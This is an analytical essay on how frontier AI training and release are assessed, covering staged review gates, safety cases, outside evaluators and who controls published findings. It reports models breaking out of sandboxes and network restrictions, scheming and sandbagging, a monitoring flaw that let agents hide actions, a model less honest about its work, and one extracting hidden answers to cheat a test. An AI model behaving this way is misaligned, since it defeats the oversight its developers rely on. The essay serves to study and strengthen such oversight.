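The source of a claim doesn't matter once the reader has checked it from start to finish, as one can with a proof. If a general's report on a plan calculates a force ratio from a count of battalions, the decision-maker can have somebody recount the battalions and redo the division. Dismissing the result because it came from the general would throw away information, and he probably knows more about the plan than anyone else.

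The objection fails when the report leaves out evidence the minister needs. Suppose the general's staff has played the offensive as a war game ten times, and his report has room to describe three games, all victories. A good plan wins 60 per cent of such games and a bad one 30 per cent. If those three were the only games played, each would double the minister's odds that the plan is good, and together they would raise her confidence from 40 to 84 per cent. But if the general picked three victories out of ten games, her confidence should rise only to 52 per cent, because a bad plan would also have produced at least three victories about 62 per cent of the time.

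A reader could check the three accounts line by line and find every word true, even if they leave out unfavourable facts. Milgrom describes a version of this problem in which a buyer can take in only a few of the facts about a product. The salesman shows her the most favourable ones, so she should assume that each of the others is no better than the worst she has seen. To apply that rule, she has to know how many facts there are in total.

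Anyone who knows the subject can spot some omissions. Chamberlain's ministers could see that the Soviet Union was missing from his list of allies. A psychiatrist reading a drug trial can notice that the rival drug's dose is too low, though a patient probably can't. But nobody who read about only three war games could tell from them that seven others had been left out.

When she can't see what the report omits, she can use its origin as evidence about the omissions. A team with no stake in the offensive would have had less reason to pick the three victories. A message's origin can even reverse its effect. In *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters*, Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce (2013) consider how negative information about a candidate could strengthen a rational voter's support for him.

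But knowing where a report came from is a crude substitute for seeing the missing records. If the general hands over all ten records and they show six victories, her estimate should be 82 per cent. If they show only the three victories he described, it should be about 10 per cent. In either case, she should stop discounting the evidence for his selection, because the full count already corrects for it.

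## Staged review of frontier AI training

The minister can study her offensive for months, and no soldier moves until she approves it. An AI company can't assess a frontier model that way, because nobody knows much of what the model can do until training is well under way, and by then the model is already acting. In *reinforcement learning*, a late stage of training, the model attempts tasks and the company's software rewards its successes. Many of the tasks involve running programs, so a model can do damage long before customers use it.

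In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A review before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the incident also showed that a company should not rely only on sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments meant to keep a model from reaching other systems.

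### Five gates

Before a training run starts, reviewers can examine the plan, including the data, the tasks, the scoring of the model's attempts and the sandbox. They can't test the model because it doesn't exist yet, but they can study how its predecessor behaved. They can also test the sandbox. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its sandbox, which provides useful evidence, although the next model may be better at escaping. Senior managers can refuse the run most cheaply at this stage because the company has not yet paid for it.

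During the run, the company saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different stages of training. Reviewers can test each copy to find out what the model can do so far and whether its behaviour is getting worse. Software can also monitor the model between checkpoints. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff had 30 minutes to show that a top-priority alert was false, and OpenAI expected them to pause the activity if they couldn't. Guidelines that OpenAI published a month later make the pause automatic if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

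The next review comes before the company's own employees use the model. At OpenAI, they may connect it to the internet, their Slack messages, the company's code and its internal systems. By then reviewers can test a nearly finished model, but their tests can miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways earlier tests had not caught. The company withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, and restored limited access. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers.

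Before release, reviewers can test the finished model together with the filters and monitoring that customers will encounter. They know more than at any earlier review, but blocking release also costs more, because the company has already paid for the training and may have promised the product. At OpenAI, leadership makes the final decision with advice from the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders.

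The last gate repeats at fixed intervals, because a released model can become more capable when its developer trains it further or gives it new tools. Reviewers can then draw on evidence from actual use, and the developer can restrict or withdraw the model. But the developer can't undo what customers have already done with the model, or take back copies if it has published the weights.

### The rules in force

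OpenAI's first framework limited development as well as release. According to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023), the company would develop a model further only if its risk score, after safeguards, was "high" or lower. The board of directors could veto decisions.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the four risk levels to two. A model with *High* capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with *Critical* capability could create new ways of causing such harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies this requirement even to models the company never plans to release. The levels cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. Under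 both the old and new rules, OpenAI itself judges how far its safeguards have reduced the risk.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports instead. Anthropic could therefore make different decisions about two models with identical test results, depending on what a rival had built. The minister's threshold likewise fell once refusing to attack had its own downside.

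The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and companies can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply. Under the Code, a developer gives the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting it on the European market. The office doesn't have to approve the report before the model's release, though the European Commission can later restrict or recall a model under the Act. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must review its reports on its most capable models at least every six months and revise them if further training or new connections increase the risk.

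The European rules and a similar law in California apply mainly after training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both sets of rules, applies the company's risk process to released models. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the danger is that a model might get around human oversight. So in practice, only the developer can refuse approval at the early gates.

### Safety cases before training continues

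On 28 September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed a stricter requirement, that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a full *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. OpenAI called a full safety case an aspiration and doubted that one for an AI model could yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

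The most detailed account of the procedure is 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The training team writes the case, which must cover containment, monitoring and training for good behaviour. A colleague then looks for flaws in the argument and separately estimates the risk in a dissent report, which the team must answer. The reviewers include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect immediately.

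The three people who can veto a run work for the same company and read the same document, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. This makes their vetoes less strict than those of three independent reviewers. With the error rates from the earlier example of two approvals, independent reviewers would all approve only 51 per cent of the safe runs and 3 per cent of the dangerous ones. The research head may also be the run's sponsor. OpenAI tries to counter this by making the leaders of a run answerable for its safety case in their performance reviews, and by opening the case to auditors and to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

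The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would add vetoes for the board and technical staff so that the power isn't held at only one level of management. He would also count an attempt as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. That seems right for this kind of gate, since reviewers can learn much the same about a model's aims from a failed escape attempt as from a successful one.

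### Why assess a whole training run

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a safety case that relies on tests of the latest checkpoint could miss *scheming*, in which a model pursues goals its developers don't want and conceals them. A scheming model can pass the final tests if it is careful about when it misbehaves and nobody can read its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other circumstances. The tendency might have been visible in its written reasoning earlier in training, but later training could have hidden it without removing it.

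Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, proposes three levels of access for outsiders. At the lowest level, outsiders test checkpoints, either by having the company run a fixed set of tests and return the results or by questioning the checkpoints directly and following up on what they find. With more access, they also inspect the training data, and could start with the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. This could show whether training had rewarded a model for scheming, which tests alone can't establish.

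The last level is a review of the developer's own decisions. Suppose a test catches a scheming model nine times out of ten. Each time the test catches the model, the developer changes the training and tries again, but the scheming survives. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version has passed is 10 per cent after one try and 41 per cent after five. If the fifth version passes, the developer may sincerely believe that it fixed the problem. As with the general's several studies, a reviewer needs the record of all five tries to interpret the last result.

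Apollo Research intends to sell or otherwise carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. It acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a real schemer emerge in training, and it is very uncertain whether scheming would be easier to detect during training than afterwards. It thinks the possibility justifies developing the method now. A company could begin by running outsiders' tests on its own checkpoints, which would reveal few of its secrets.

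### How outsiders test a safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case claiming that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to do so, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined the safety case in detail from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

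Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They read it separately before discussing it, so that they wouldn't all adopt one person's objections. When they checked what the claim covered, they found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". The company had said elsewhere that this was for society to decide, so the reviewers defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

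Next the reviewers looked for ways to cause severe harm without much stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after faulty software sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes. Neither failure required anyone to hide anything. The Knight loss falls below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion, but the CrowdStrike failure is enough to refute DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, though it doesn't show that Gemini could do the same.

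They also used the reasoning behind the likelihood ratio to weigh DeepMind's tests, but gave no numbers because the tests overlapped and the probabilities would have been largely subjective. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini was not as stealthy as top humans on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the same claim about actual use. DeepMind had not ruled out *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

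Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, each a structured argument that the safety case was inadequate. One was about the tests and another about the reliance on human oversight. The third was that product tests can't justify such a serious decision unless somebody also examines how the company works.

Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was unsafe. This is a good way to counter a developer's optimism, but it also makes the reviewers advocates. They had little contact with DeepMind, so some of the analysis they found missing may exist inside the company. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide anything, and their review appeared about ten months after the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Still, six people working part-time without secret documents found faults in the central argument, so this kind of review is feasible.

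### Proposals for compulsory vetting

All the vetoes in OpenAI's guidelines belong to people inside the company. In September 2026, OpenAI also asked for outside rules. Lehane (2026), its head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company wanted Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do, and that it would support state laws until then.

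According to thezvi, Florida's attorney general asked a court for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party approved its guardrails. The order would give outsiders real power to refuse approval, but it would bind only one company. The court might also reject it, and some commentators doubted that it was compatible with the First Amendment.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI later proposed successive limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, with developers required to demonstrate safeguards at each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), they did not specify where the limits would lie or how a company would pass the check, two details that would largely determine how strict such a law was.

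### A reviewer who can't refuse

Suppose a law requires an outside review but lets the developer proceed whatever the reviewer finds. Continuing a run is worth 1 to the developer, and a serious incident would cause losses of 4 to the developer and 16 to everyone else. The developer gains on average by continuing if the chance of an incident is below 25 per cent, but counting everyone's losses lowers that limit to 5 per cent. If the reviewer puts the chance at 15 per cent, the developer can accept that figure and still choose to continue.

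If the reviewer publishes the figure, a developer that ignores it may face lawsuits and lose customers after an incident. If this raises the developer's own loss from 4 to 8, its limit falls to 12.5 per cent and it stops. A reviewer without a veto can therefore have some effect if outsiders see the report and can impose losses on the developer. But if the chance were 10 per cent, the developer would still continue when it should stop.

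A deadline weakens the reviewer. American drug companies may begin human trials 30 days after applying, but the regulator can stop them by imposing a hold. If an AI reviewer can only comment, and the developer may proceed after 30 days, the review is just a waiting period. The DeepMind review took about four person-months for a single round. Finishing it in 30 days would require four people working full time, with all the records available on the first day. A developer could comply with the law by sending the records on the twentieth day, which would leave the reviewers ten days. The 30 days should start only when the reviewer confirms that the records are complete, though a reviewer could then stall by withholding confirmation.

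### Thresholds that the developer interprets

A reviewer with a veto may never get to use it if the developer decides whether a model has reached the threshold for review. Suppose the threshold is completing half of a set of test tasks, and the model succeeds at each task one time in five. It completes about 20 per cent of the tasks with one attempt at each, which is below the threshold, but about 67 per cent with five independent attempts, which is above it. A developer that chooses the number of attempts can therefore in effect choose the result. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) found that Anthropic's first policy gave little justification for its numerical thresholds and had no adequate way to hold a developer to account for rating a model too low.

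Developers don't always interpret thresholds in their own favour. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra, a model then in development, *might* have Critical cyber capability, and it imposed stricter monitoring and security without waiting for proof. This reading of the threshold is sensible because it puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the model is below it. But OpenAI chose that reading itself, and a developer under more pressure could choose another. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body in 2027, which could at least stop each of them from writing its own definition.

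### Delay, rivals and immature tests

Reviews and safeguards slow development. OpenAI reported great cost and delays from its stricter security in 2026, and estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. But, as with a new bomber, a review delays a training run only if the run has to wait for it. Apollo Research points out that outsiders can study checkpoints while training continues, whereas tests of the finished model delay its release. A gate removes this saving in time, because training cannot resume until the checkpoint passes.

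A company that stops alone may also lose ground to one that doesn't. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The company would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Common rules would be better because they delay every company they cover, but they might not cover foreign developers. How much that matters depends on the American lead over China, which Westover (2026) puts at several months in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. If the lead is four months, an 11-day pause uses up about a tenth of it.

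Westover mainly objects that nobody knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe. Safety cases will therefore rest on loose judgement while companies press for approval, and he expects dangerous models to receive official approval. He also thinks requiring approval before deployment comes too late. A dangerous model can be stolen even if the company that trained it keeps it in-house, and a company that must stop when a test goes badly has a reason to avoid the test. He would restrict the use of recent models in AI research now, for instance by barring any model less than six months old, and develop the science of risk assessment in the meantime.

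OpenAI's proposal partly answers the point about timing, because its gate comes before a training run continues, but it doesn't answer the point about judgement. Karnofsky (2024) offers a reply in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, arguing that mature methods could take decades, so companies should adopt rough ones early and revise them often. Critics, he argues, should ask how often companies revise their methods and whether they settle the open questions. This is persuasive where mistakes can be corrected, as when reviewers misjudge an early checkpoint in a sound sandbox and can try again next month. It is much less persuasive for a model whose first serious failure could be irreversible. Westover's fixed limits have an advantage in that case, because nobody needs to measure the model to apply them.

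The LessWrong post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* raises a related problem. The 2023 framework treated unknown dangers as a separate category, while under the 2025 version OpenAI revises the framework once such dangers become known. The failures that OpenAI's tests missed in July 2026 are an example of this problem.

### What stopped work in 2026

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 give some idea of how often an assessment stops anything.

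| What OpenAI stopped | What led to it |
|---|---|
| Internal access to a model for long tasks (July) | Failures during internal use |
| Research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access (July) | The Hugging Face incident |
| Many research tasks involving Astra (August) | An assessment that Astra might have Critical cyber capability |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, for two weeks (announced in August) | The incident and the Astra assessment |
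| Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days (September) | A model in training got past the network restrictions |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Internal tests |

Three of the six followed something that had gone wrong, two followed an assessment, and one followed both. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August while it gathered more evidence from smaller ones. According to its post *Path to Astra*, it restarted that run on 28 August. Free Press Journal reports that the company denied acting solely because of the Hugging Face breach, and the Astra assessment makes the denial plausible.

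The count probably understates what assessments do, because an incident that affects another company becomes public, while a review that stops a bad run may never be reported. But the July and September incidents both began in research, where no release test could have caught them in time. A good review before the run might have found the gap that a configuration error left in the network restrictions.

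GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of an assessment leading to a refusal. OpenAI found in tests that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to act without permission. The company cancelled the release, though Altman described this as a normal product decision. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, so the next versions will have to pass the earlier gates again.

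## Who commissions assessments of AI systems

OpenAI's staff trained GPT-6.1 Astra, tested it and interpreted the results, and the company's leaders then decided not to release it. OpenAI was the sponsor, because it had planned to sell the model, as well as the commissioner, assessor and decision-maker, whereas the general in the earlier examples had to persuade a minister.

The refusal shows that a company can reject its own model. But if OpenAI had approved the model on the same results, outsiders could not easily have known, because OpenAI owned the results.

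A company that brings in an outside assessor doesn't carry out the assessment itself, but it still decides whether to have one, who does it, which model it covers and how to respond to the findings. A flattering assessment would hurt a company that wants to find its models' faults, but could help one that wants to reassure customers, investors or a regulator. The agreements that OpenAI announced with four outside organisations on 16 November 2026 serve both purposes. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said that public reports from independent assessors would show people how AI companies manage risk. But one of the four, Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

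### Who chooses the assessor, and who pays

The assessor in most of the cases below is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, funded by donations. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic give it access to their models and let it use them for free. A company that disliked METR's findings could deny it future access, much as the general could deny a consultancy future army work.

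METR would then have few other ways to get access to models. An outsider can't test an unreleased model unless the owner agrees. Of the 15 model evaluations METR lists from March 2023 to September 2026, it carried out 12 in partnership with the developer. The three it did without the developer's involvement were all of Chinese models that were already public.

METR has been open about how working with AI companies affects its assessments. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have protected them well against security measures. It acknowledged leaving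 out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although a regulator would want such comparisons when deciding which company to inspect first.

METR depends on AI companies for access, but it has still disagreed with them. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, which METR considered weak evidence because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. If METR's dependence on access biases its work, the bias probably affects what it leaves out more than what it concludes. The German experts who gave similar ratings but chose different evidence were biased in much the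 same way.

Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first *embedded evaluator*. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its internal models, records and staff. Anthropic pays Faculty and has other business with Accenture, so Accenture could lose more than Faculty's fee if a report displeased Anthropic. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. When Anthropic announced its choice in September 2026, it said it was still working out what Faculty could see and how Faculty would report.

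OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers all four credible but thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire isn't desperate to please OpenAI, though it may hope for a better offer.

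OpenAI can also, in many cases, approve each member of an assessor's team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, as disclosed in the article. OpenAI could use this veto to keep out the most sceptical researcher, but it has less influence than if it could appoint the most optimistic one. In the earlier example of five teams, excluding the most pessimistic team would raise the average estimate from 48 to 52 per cent.

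### What the assessors can see

In September 2026 Sam Altman said that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. The November agreements grant less.

Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, and that the reasoning behind any such subversion would be detectable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that their access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or a risk to intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold data just because it could be unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names.

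METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within that run. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted researchers to have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, using models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

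These limits let OpenAI set much of the question, as the general did when he asked about the river crossings. But the questions are good. A sceptic would want to know whether training had rewarded subversion, and examining the largest run is a harder test than examining a small one that OpenAI knew to be clean.

Critics objected more to the limits on conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx was concerned because assessors learn from employees what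 they have missed. An assessor who doesn't know about a failed experiment can't request its records, and the engineer who remembers it may not be on the list.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. That seems right on the published terms, because assessors need permission to talk to some staff, which few employees do.

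An earlier investigation at OpenAI suggests how much access matters. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days there investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Reuters reports that they spent six days over three visits, and that OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. If they had stopped after two days, they would have relied on incomplete records. Even six days may not have been enough, because they had too much to read and gave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's.

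In a separate exercise between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to study how OpenAI monitors its own agents. OpenAI let them see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI had apparently missed this flaw, and the researchers would have struggled to find it without seeing the code. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified this.

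OpenAI also dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. They later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's September statement "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. The OpenAI statement quoted by Boise State Public Radio defends the assessments, and the article gives no reason for the dismissals, so the dismissals don't show that OpenAI punished anyone for supporting outside evaluation. Still, an employee on the approved list might speak less freely to Apollo after seeing a colleague in Korbak's position lose his job.

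### Who controls the published text

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over publications on 5 October. One person said Anthropic's position towards some evaluators seemed to have changed by 8 October.

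Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. It reserved a right to comment on and approve reports by new firms until it had a working relationship with them. This would apply to Faculty if Anthropic counts it as new. OpenAI replied that it did not want the right to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Both replies are consistent with Reuters' account of the first days of October.

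The companies have secrets to protect, and they worry that evaluators could carry them to a rival. What makes a model dangerous often also makes it valuable. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and banning evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. If that ban applied to whole evaluation organisations, it would protect secrets but leave each one dependent on a single company.

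A right of approval can matter even if the company doesn't use it. METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish its evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

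The terms of five assessments in 2026 differed most in whether readers would find out that something was missing.

| Subject of the assessment | What the company could do to the public text | What readers could learn about it |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents inside four companies (February to March) | Redact its own non-public information, or leave the exercise silently | METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant |
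| GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | Block conclusions that depended on non-public information | METR disclosed this right and said its conclusions had not changed |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its agents (July to August) | Redact sensitive information from a broad summary | The assessors could not disclose the redactions |
| The pace of Anthropic's progress (August to October) | Redact confidential evidence | METR disclosed that most of its best evidence was missing |
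| Subversion by OpenAI's models (agreed in November) | Redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions |

Milgrom's buyer could treat silence as bad news only because she knew the salesman was withholding something. If a fifth company had joined METR's exercise in February, disliked its private report and left, readers would not have known. Apollo's terms are better in this respect. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. A careful reader would take a refusal as a bad sign, which gives OpenAI a reason to confirm even awkward facts.

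Companies can also influence a text without redacting it. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after comments from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they admitted that, while drafting and editing, they had considered the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident.

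### A finding with most of its evidence removed

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, was heavily redacted, but the company did not change the report's conclusions. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. The company plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place before then. In August it reported that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". It invited METR to examine its internal data for 11 weeks and interview its researchers.

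METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. The speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that treats advanced AI as a grave danger. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors.

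METR used Anthropic's private figures to check the August statement that the speed-up was "less than a factor of 2", and got 1.97. The statement was therefore correct, but nobody can measure such a speed-up to two decimal places, and a reader would hardly have guessed from the wording that Anthropic was practically at the threshold. METR concluded that the August report "overall understates" the acceleration.

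METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. METR disclosed that, for the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster, increasing the danger METR was worried about.

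This is a serious argument, but the redactions also prevented a proper debate. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that a one-off jump from a much larger training run could explain part of the trend in test scores, and that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast once he allowed for it. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were the only part of METR's analysis that Anthropic hadn't redacted, not METR's main reason. METR can't use the redacted evidence to answer Ord, who can't examine it himself.

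It is hard to say which result Anthropic would have preferred. A fast pace would alarm regulators and oblige the company to tighten its security, but it might attract investors, and Anthropic planned to list its shares that month. The company later wrote in a filing for the listing that it had crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expected from its next models, and that it was evaluating the implications. METR's report may have influenced that judgement, but by then Anthropic was also considering newer models.

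### Government institutes

Government institutes, mainly the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, don't need an AI company's money. But they tested OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements, so they depended on the company's consent, much as METR does.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. CAISI's experts at first thought OpenAI's defences made the flaws useless to an attacker, but when they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, the resulting attack worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone take control of the computer systems the agent could reach and impersonate the user on websites.

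The public learned about this from OpenAI, which by then could report cooperation and better security. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI listed the American and British institutes among its outside testers, along with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It added that it reported their findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide which findings are relevant.

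Governments also have interests, such as winning an international AI race and buying AI for their armies. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. An official tester could therefore face pressure from its own government even if the company applied none. The Pentagon's testing office faced such pressure when Hegseth cut its staff.

The pool of experts is also small. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR is working with the British institute, belongs to an American government consortium on AI safety and gives technical help to the European AI Office. Regulators benefit from advisers who have seen inside AI companies, but a regulator that asks METR to check METR's own assessment of a company won't get an independent second opinion.

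### Published comparisons of models

Most people never read a risk assessment, but they do see tables ranking AI models by test score. Developers usually publish such a table when they release a model and can choose which tests to include. Even an honest test run by someone else can give very different results, depending on the software around the model and the scoring rules.

A *harness* is the software that gives a model its tools and memory and sets how many attempts it gets. Suppose a tester gives one model the same set of puzzles twice. The model solves 60 per cent with the standard harness the tester uses for every developer's models, and 95 per cent with a harness that uses the developer's own features for managing what information the model has available as it works.

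Both scores are useful, for different decisions. A buyer comparing the model with a rival needs the 60, because the 95 reflects both the model and its developer's software. Someone deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs the highest score that any harness can produce, since customers and anyone who steals the model will use the best software they can get. A table comparing the 95 with a rival's score on the standard harness would be badly misleading, even though every number in it would be accurate.

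Scoring rules matter too, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
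|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

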